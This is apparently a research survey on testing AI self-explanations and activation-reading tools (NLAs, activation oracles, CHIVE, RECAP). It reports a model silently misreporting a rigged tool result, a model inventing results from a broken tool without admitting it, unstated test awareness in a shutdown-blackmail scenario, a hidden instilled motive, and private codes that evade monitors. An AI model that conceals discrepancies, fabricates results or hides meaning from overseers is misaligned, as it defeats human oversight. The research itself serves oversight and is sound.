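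This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because a "mouse" direction might make the model mention mice whether or not it had planned to mention a rabbit.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token and added the resulting direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random direction of the same kind. The edit did not name the new answer, so the model had to combine the altered belief with the rest of the prompt. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

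### A tool result that the model did not report

While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The system prompt told the model that the user could not see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would reasonably assume that the tool had returned 491.

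The verbaliser's explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later used this stored answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and when the model produced its final answer, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's.

Some explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but their interpretation of the references to deception rests on the verbaliser's text alone, so it deserves less confidence.

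### Which claims tend to be false

The verbaliser's explanations often contain made-up details. To measure how often, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model extract and check the explanations' claims about that text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation gave the correct topic but named a source that does not appear in the passage.

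Claims about themes were true most often, followed by claims about names, then claims about details such as quotations. False claims were usually still related to the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant through training, although the reconstructions improved.

Claims that appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Repetition is useful but limited evidence, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbaliser translates them all, so it could make the same mistake several times.

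On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But the results for single passages were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

All of these figures concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check directly, unlike claims that a model "suspects a test" or "planned a rhyme". There is little reason to assume that a verbaliser that misquotes the text describes the model's reasoning more accurately. The researchers advise looking for themes and confirming them by other methods.

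In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps in the usual way, then for 50 more in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This substantially improved accuracy. When they applied a similar penalty throughout training, the text became vague instead. In one example, the text from an ordinary NLA wrongly named a Korean language club at a particular university, while the text from the penalised NLA described an "academic event" that involved "Korean language or cultural participation".

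The judge compared each explanation with the passage and with several continuations of it. It neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. The improvement therefore doesn't show how accurate those claims are, although they are the ones of most interest to an overseer.

### Good reconstruction from false statements

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough to identify an activation, which is different from describing it correctly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof of a related point. Let σ be any rule that swaps each possible text for another, with no two texts becoming the same. Suppose the verbaliser writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor undoes the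 swap before it does anything else. Then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

and the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. If σ exchanges "reward" and "penalty", a person who reads the new explanations will believe the opposite of what the old ones said. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that an explanation means what it appears to mean. The proof does not show that real NLAs drift this far, since the warm start pushes them towards ordinary English.

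Denamganaï notes that training does not reliably correct a bad start, citing an experiment by Zhang and Turner. They warm-started an NLA on deliberately implausible statements. By the end of training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

Other robustness tests of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, were more encouraging. When every warm-start explanation ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the NLA dropped the demand within 100 training steps. It also removed nearly all of the praise for Carthage that the experimenters had added throughout the explanations. Training seems to remove text that takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false statement that varies with the activation can still help, so training can leave it in. In the standard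 NLA, the share of plausible claims fell during training from 21% to 7.6%, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant error rate in theirs.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measures how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The first step is to rescale the similarity between the reconstruction ĥ and the activation h:

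r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A language model then changes one claim c in the explanation to a false alternative and leaves the rest alone. The drop is

Δr(c) = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with c flipped)

If the drop exceeds a threshold, Dingeto calls the claim "grounded", meaning only that the reconstruction depends on it. The claim can still be false or describe something the model didn't use. A claim in a self-explanation has to meet a much higher standard to count as grounded.

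Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The NLA reconstructed activations well from its explanations (r = 0.84), but flipping a claim rarely mattered.

| Threshold for the drop | Claims that the reconstruction depends on |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

Dingeto describes the roughly 2% figure as a lower bound because the test misses a lot. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would be nearer 7.5% (2.1 / 0.28), which is still low. Repetition could also hide some dependence. If an explanation mentions Korea four times, changing one mention may barely affect the reconstruction.

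The editing also needs care. One editing model changed the intended claim and nothing else in 68.4% of cases, and its oversized edits inflated the share of claims counted as "grounded" about sevenfold. The model Dingeto used for the final figures made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Further tests suggest that the score depends mostly on the general subject. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of the score, while masking its content words left 4%. After correcting for chance, probes recovered specific facts from the activations with about 6% accuracy, compared with about 18% for the overall topic. Many of the details were probably never in the activation, in which case the verbaliser could only guess them.

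### Private codes

To know exactly which claims were true, Dingeto also built a toy setting. Small networks learned to predict stories made from a template with gaps for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took each activation after the first three had appeared but before the last two, and trained an NLA on these activations. For one story, it produced an explanation with a reconstruction score of 0.94:

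| Gap | In the story | In the explanation | Drop when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on "market", "mirror" and "paint", which are false, and hardly at all on "Mia", which is true. The activation could not have contained the activity, because the activity had not yet come up in the story. Dingeto calls such words private codes. Training the verbaliser and reconstructor together gave the words a use unrelated to their ordinary meaning.

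Codes appeared in all five standard runs. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbaliser. On the coded gaps, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages in their own NLAs and found little evidence of them. Shuffling the points in an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Dingeto's paraphrase result for the released Qwen NLA agrees with this.

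These tests would detect a code in the spelling, order or style of the text. They could easily miss a code that uses "mirror" to mean "compass", because a faithful paraphrase or French translation would still mention a mirror. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is a better test. Denamganaï did this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using each one's reconstructor to judge which of several accounts best matched the other's explanations. Gemma's explanations were harder for the outside reconstructor to use, but Qwen's were not, so Gemma's NLA seems to have developed some private conventions.

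It is unclear how far the toy result extends to large models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit their warm start with keeping explanations readable, because in some early runs without it the explanations became garbled even as the FVE rose. But Dingeto's toy NLAs also started from correct descriptions and still developed codes.

### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto first tried two more obvious fixes, and both failed. The first rewarded the verbaliser for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but mainly because the verbaliser restructured its sentences, and the independent test showed no improvement. The second fix, moving the model's activations towards their own reconstructions, was worse because it erased content that probes had been able to read.

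The method that worked, RECAP, trains the model itself to keep chosen content readable. During training, small linear predictors read an activation and try to recover that content. Their error is added to the usual loss for predicting text:

total loss = text-prediction loss + w × predictors' loss

where w sets the balance between the two. The correct answers come from the text, not from an NLA. Dingeto then discards the predictors and measures readability with newly trained probes, in case the predictors and the model have developed a private code of their own.

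In the toy setting, new probes could decode all of the chosen content. The text generated by new NLAs described it correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. Dingeto then tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, with 64 chosen words. The probe scores below are AUCs, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

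| Measure on Pythia-160M | With RECAP | Without |
|---|---|---|
| New probe detects whether a chosen word occurred | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Words stated by the verbaliser that were true | 44–46% | 6% |
| Probe ranks the verbaliser's true claims above its false ones | 0.965 | 0.823 |
| Probe ranks true claims above lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high | 0.952 | 0.508 |

The last row comes from a test in which an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with the false word that did the least damage to the reconstruction. This avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random lie, so the reconstruction score was almost useless as a lie detector. Although the adversary could not edit the activations that the probes read, the probe on the ordinary model still fell to chance. The probe detected the lies only where RECAP had made the content readable.

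RECAP had little measurable effect on Pythia's ability to predict text, but for words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. Even for chosen words, the verbaliser was wrong more than half the time, so the probe was more reliable. Pythia-160M is also tiny by current standards.

When Dingeto continued training without the predictors, most of the improvement in readability disappeared within 250 steps, and even newly trained probes could not recover it. Ordinary probe drift, in which a model's representations shift during training but still contain the information, is easier to repair. A probe fitted earlier falls to near chance within about 1,500 steps, but a linear transformation plus a constant offset, fitted to old and new activations without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases Dingeto tried.

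RECAP also shows what an activation contains, but not whether the model uses it. Patching the activations that held the chosen content barely changed Pythia's behaviour.

### Telling a true account from a similar false one

A person who reads an explanation usually wants to decide whether some account of the model is true. Denamganaï tested this with about 95 real conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of it, then eight false versions with one or two claims changed. A judge model ranked the nine accounts using either the NLA's explanation of one activation or the transcript. The result is

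gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the score is how often the judge ranks the true account above a false one, and the floor is the score when it sees evidence from the wrong conversation. If the floor is 0.60, a gain of 12% means a score of only 0.65.

Judges that read the explanations gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% for judges that read the transcript. The explanations were fairly good, however, at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. This fits Dingeto's finding that the explanations convey the subject better than the details.

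The transcript was bound to do well here, because it settles every claim in the test. For such a claim Y, with explanation z, activation h and transcript T, the mutual information satisfies

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

so the explanation cannot contain more about Y than the transcript does. Reading one activation is also harder than following a theme across many tokens, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend.

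Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript does not settle. A linear probe could detect this from the activation for both models, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. An explanation can thus omit a cause even when the activation it describes contains evidence of it. Bazzani and Mossing saw no improvement on a similar question after the first 100 training steps. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues' finding that NLAs and related tools did no better than the transcript alone at predicting how prompt edits would change behaviour.

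### What the model knows but does not state

The main attraction of NLAs is that they may reveal things a model leaves out. One of Anthropic's safety tests gives Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, the model declined and never mentioned that this might be a test, but the verbaliser wrote that the situation felt like "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

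Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such unstated awareness of being tested by taking explanations at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as aware if any explanation referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the model's responses counted as aware 16% of the time on a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion, and 26% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate for real conversations was below 1%.

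Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate responded to changes that should affect it. Pushing the activations towards a direction for "this is a test" raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same. This is fairly strong evidence that the rate tracks something real about how test-like a situation appears to the model.

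The percentages themselves mean much less. If the explanations were independent, 16% of responses would be marked as aware even if only one explanation in 290 mentioned testing. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate of awareness than the model's own words did, because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentence.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for unstated knowledge whose truth they could check. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where the model invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of activations from the invented text used phrases such as "mock license records". Explanations of honest responses contained similar signs only about 1% of the time. They also asked Qwen to guess a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language. It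 did better from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text itself with almost every wording of the question.

However, a verbaliser's text can also include knowledge from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive, which its developers had instilled partly through documents about an invented study. Automated auditors with an NLA found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, and auditors with other tools found it less than 3% of the time. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. When it named the study, that information may have come from its weights instead of the activation. Either source would help an auditor, but only information from the activation would show that the model was representing the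 study at that moment.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as "What is the model recommending?". It is a fine-tuned copy of the model, and its prompt contains a placeholder where the researcher inserts the activation h. Near the start of the network, the oracle's own activation r at that position becomes

r′ = r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

and the oracle then writes its answer as usual. It has no reconstructor. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know, including what a hidden system prompt said and which words came before or after the activation. In an example from Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, an oracle identified a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never say.

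Oracles are convenient because they answer specific questions, but the question can also help an oracle guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA explanation is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian. Their oracles' scores shifted by about 10% in either direction when they reworded a question.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used activations from text in which the model had already committed to an answer, so a working oracle should have identified it. The researchers kept the activations the same and changed only the question.

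| Question to the oracle | Correct |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

They conclude that a negative answer is uninformative unless the same wording has worked on a case with a known answer. The positive result is also weaker than it looks, because the last question offers only two options and random guessing would get 11 or more out of 16 right about one time in ten. An oracle that favoured "walk" could do better than chance without using the activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents its two options, evaluation and deployment, in both orders and averages the results to reduce bias from their order.

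*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles made up details when pressed. Much of their training consists of predicting nearby words, so they can recover the text around an activation and answer from that, without detecting anything the text leaves out. This explains many of their apparent successes. An online account of the tests, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that an oracle scored an AUC of only 0.55 at predicting which of two answers the model was about to give.

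Better training helps somewhat. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trained oracles on the model's own output, with questions designed to require more than recovering the nearby text, and found modest but significant reductions in vagueness and invention. Oracles still need to be compared with simpler methods. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle flagged three statements in a model's description of a film, including two of the description's three factual errors. Asking the model follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well.

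An oracle's answer also comes with no indication of how confident the oracle is. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate this on the secret-word task. When they could list the possible words in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each one directly. This made all four oracles more accurate, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method did. This method suits a secret word or a choice between walking and driving. It is harder to apply to "why did the model say this?", because the list of candidates may not include the true reason.

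## Prediction tests: does the explanation say what the model would do otherwise?

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age decided it. If that explanation is correct, the model's answer may change for a younger patient with the same symptoms. Anyone who can query the model again can check this without access to its activations. This kind of test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do on changed inputs.

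### Measuring what an explanation adds

Observers can often guess a model's behaviour without an explanation, so a fair test has to subtract those guesses. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do so as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second, similar question.
3. A predictor, which is another language model, sees both questions and the first answer. It predicts the second answer once without the explanation and once with it.
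4. The first model answers the second question, and the researchers score both predictions.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For Gemma 3 4B, the predictors were right 70.37% of the time without explanations and 81.19% with them, a gain of 10.82 percentage points. They could have gained at most 29.63 points, so the normalised gain is 10.82 / 29.63, or 36.5%. A normalised gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative one means they made the predictors less accurate.

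The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, each with two possible answers, about subjects such as diabetes, income and traffic dilemmas. They mostly took the second question in a pair from the same real dataset as the first, with at most two features changed, so that it described a plausible case. Every model's explanations improved prediction on average across five predictors, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

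Size mattered mainly for the weakest models. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose steadily from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion. But Gemma 3 4B scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B, and Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4%) scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%).

Some explanations failed badly despite these averages. The normalised gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the traffic dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved. For 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong.

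Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations.

The gain was also smaller for stronger predictors, at about 5 points for the two strongest and 11 to 12 points for the other three. Without explanations, the predictors often predicted a change that didn't happen, and the explanations roughly halved this error for the three weaker ones. Any text that supports the original answer might therefore produce some of the gain, whether or not it describes the model's reasons.

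### Explanations written by other models

To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
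| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations improved predictions more than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other models were stronger. But the other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of it comes from information that any capable model can supply, such as which symptoms usually matter.

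The remainder is good evidence that the explanations contain some information specific to the model, but that information may not come from the computation that produced the answer. For example, a model that relies more heavily than usual on cholesterol in its diagnoses may also mention it more often than usual in its explanations, because the same parameters produce both.

### Predicting the answer without describing the mechanism

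A prediction test can't replace a test of mechanism, because a false explanation can predict well. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its sum described the school method. Someone who couldn't add could use that method to predict the model's answer to almost any sum that it gets right, although the traced circuit contains no carrying. A true explanation can also have a gain of zero. If an observer who can add is told that a stored entry for 6 and 9 produced the final 5, their prediction doesn't improve, because they already expect 95.

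The two accounts make different predictions only where the two methods would produce different errors. If the model answered 105, a bad estimate of the sum's size would explain the error, but a forgotten carry would not. A tester who wants to learn about the mechanism has to look for such cases.

### Asking for the smallest change

A user can also ask the model to supply the changed input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven models predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features, then asked each model what would have to be different for its prediction to flip. Each dataset had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could collect the model's prediction for every case and find exactly where the predictions changed.

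They call a proposed change valid if it flips the prediction in a new conversation. For valid changes, they also measured

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original case, x′ is the model's proposal and x* is the nearest case that flips the prediction. The distance d is 1 between opposite extremes of the dataset.

| Result | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
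|---|---|---|
| Valid proposals, income data, average of seven models | 97.14% | 36.30% |
| Proposals that matched the smallest possible change, all data | 2.89% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance for o3 on income, houses and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When OpenAI's o3 had to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its proposals were the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. These proposals are valid, but the user learns almost nothing from them about how the model values houses. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, only about 40% of o3's proposals were valid, though those were very close to the boundary.

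The models seem to have failed because they don't predict their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never explicitly tried to do so, and instructing it to try raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%. The failures did not come from unstable predictions, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid proposals on the income data stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Nor did they come from an inability to measure distance, since o3 picked the nearest of four cases every time in a separate test.

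These results are compatible with the positive ones. An explanation that correctly lists age as important helps an observer predict the effect of a large change in age, even if the model cannot identify the age at which its answer flips. Self-explanations are therefore more trustworthy about which factors matter than about thresholds.

### CHIVE: investigating behaviour by editing prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, extend prediction tests to ordinary conversations. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four stages:

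1. Sample: the model under study writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Screen: another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Investigate: an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify: a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion.

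In one case, a prompt contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed max and min to a and b. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%, so names that suggest limits seem to cause the mistake.

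CHIVE can also catch a false reason that sounds sensible. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, in all 30 responses and reasoned that the show was "a big hit". When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Like the shoppers who chose stockings, the model didn't mention position in its reasoning.

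Karvonen and colleagues treat such conclusions as claims about behaviour, not about internal computation. The experiments show that the parameter names affect Gemma's answer, but not how.

### Why activation readers did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used the measured outcomes to test tools that read activations. An agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 points. The researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15, so that the correct answers were clear. Some agents could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder.

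The table gives AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any agent. Allowing more calls made no difference, and neither did an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings.

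The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The NLA's text explicitly connected the two for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but the transcript already contained nearly all of that information, so adding the clues to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUC by just 0.001.

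The tools also made agents more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's text described famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. The NLA may have described the activation correctly, but its description made the agent's prediction worse.

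Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. They did not let agents intervene on the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment, so the result is not evidence against activation patching. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The activations may also contain the relevant causal information in a form that current tools do not detect.

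Anyone who can query the model can run these edits themselves, so the test is a proxy for harder cases where nobody can. In a blog post of the same name, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what this means for system cards, the reports AI companies publish about their tests of new models. Anthropic's system cards use such tools for claims like "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The behaviours in such claims are more sophisticated than a coding mistake and might have clearer internal representations. Investigators also tend to focus on unusually specific outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the test.

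But the claim about the bypass is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had considered the bypass illegitimate, and that is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from these tools only as suggestive evidence and, ideally, checking them with interventions. They also suggest that system cards separate what the transcript already shows from what only the tool revealed.

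An example from Opus 4.6 supports this last suggestion. When the model ignored the rigged tool result, the NLA suggested that the model had already computed the answer itself. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and both guessed this explanation first in 10 of 10 attempts.

### Training models to predict themselves

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained a model to say, given its own transcript and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change its behaviour. They then tested it on hint experiments, which were not in the training data. The table shows how often each model said that removing the hint would change its answer.

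| Model and type of hint | When it was true, before → after training | When it was false, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Half the cases were true and half false, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 50% to about 87% on opinions and 65% on exam questions. The larger model's accuracy rose from 50% to about 56% on opinions and from 59% to 72% on exam questions, but it still missed most of the cases in which a hint had changed its answer.

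Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at reporting when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On ordinary conversations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used the results of interventions to train Qwen3-8B to predict whether and how its output would change after activation patching or the removal of a hint. The model's prediction was exactly right in 64.0% of the patching cases and 83.4% of the hint cases, up from 5.0% and 8.9% before training. The paper still warns that people should always validate such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

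### Privileged access or good guessing?

A model could learn to predict itself from the training examples alone, as an outsider would. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) test whether a model also has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider cannot get from those examples. They train one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it has privileged access.

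The models predicted simple properties of their own and each other's short answers, such as the second character. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted them with 31.8%, despite being the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted them with 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

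The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Afterwards, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out what it would answer and then reporting a property of that answer. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs such as stories. It would also make privileged access limited evidence about explanations, because a model could correctly predict what it would have answered without a hint by working through the question again, using no record of how the hint affected its first answer.

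The advantage is also inconsistent. At predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama, Llama itself scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage on CHIVE's claims for either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, yet *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found a large advantage with the same two models. Llama, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored only 54.1% on patching and 58.1% on hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model needs more data to learn its general tendencies across varied behaviour before any private information can help.

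Even where a model has an advantage in explaining itself, a closely related model may share it. When *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's internal features, the model's own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100. Those from its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, and those from Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The advantage on this task seems to come from having similar activations, which a close relative also has.

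### Do existing tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, particularly tests that change the input and compare the outputs. They exclude simulatability in a footnote, but their three reasons also apply to it.

Their first reason is that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. This is a serious problem for any test that uses a single run, but repeated sampling addresses it. With 30 responses to each prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 13 percentage points, and CHIVE's threshold of 50 points is almost four times that.

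They also point out that models are sensitive to trivial changes in wording, such as a missing comma, so an edit may change the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Karvonen and colleagues had an agent repeat each edit from a description of its intent, and kept only the claims that it could reproduce, roughly 90% of them. This makes the remaining claims more reliable, but it excludes behaviour that depends on exact wording.

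Finally, altered inputs may look unnatural and cause refusals, or the model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reduces the first problem by drawing the second question from real data. When the model ignores the input, the result is often informative. If its explanation is that certain words decided its answer, but it gives the same answer without them, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can count as evidence against the explanation. The main exception is when other words in the text were enough to produce the answer.

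These are reasons to improve the tests rather than run fewer of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge explanations by actionability, meaning how well they help people make decisions and act. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires a way to test faithfulness.

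## What ungrounded claims mean for oversight

A bank that uses a language model to screen loan applications may have to justify a refusal to the applicant and a regulator. It could ask the model for its reasons and have auditors test them. The audit below and its results are invented. In it, the auditors can query the model without limit and can read and change its activations.

The application gives a take-home income of £1,500 a month and requests a loan with repayments of £600 a month. The model refuses it. The auditors ask why, and keep asking until the model has nothing further to offer. Its replies form an explanation chain of five claims:

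1. "The income field was low."
2. "By that I mean that the income decided it. With a higher income, I would have approved the loan."
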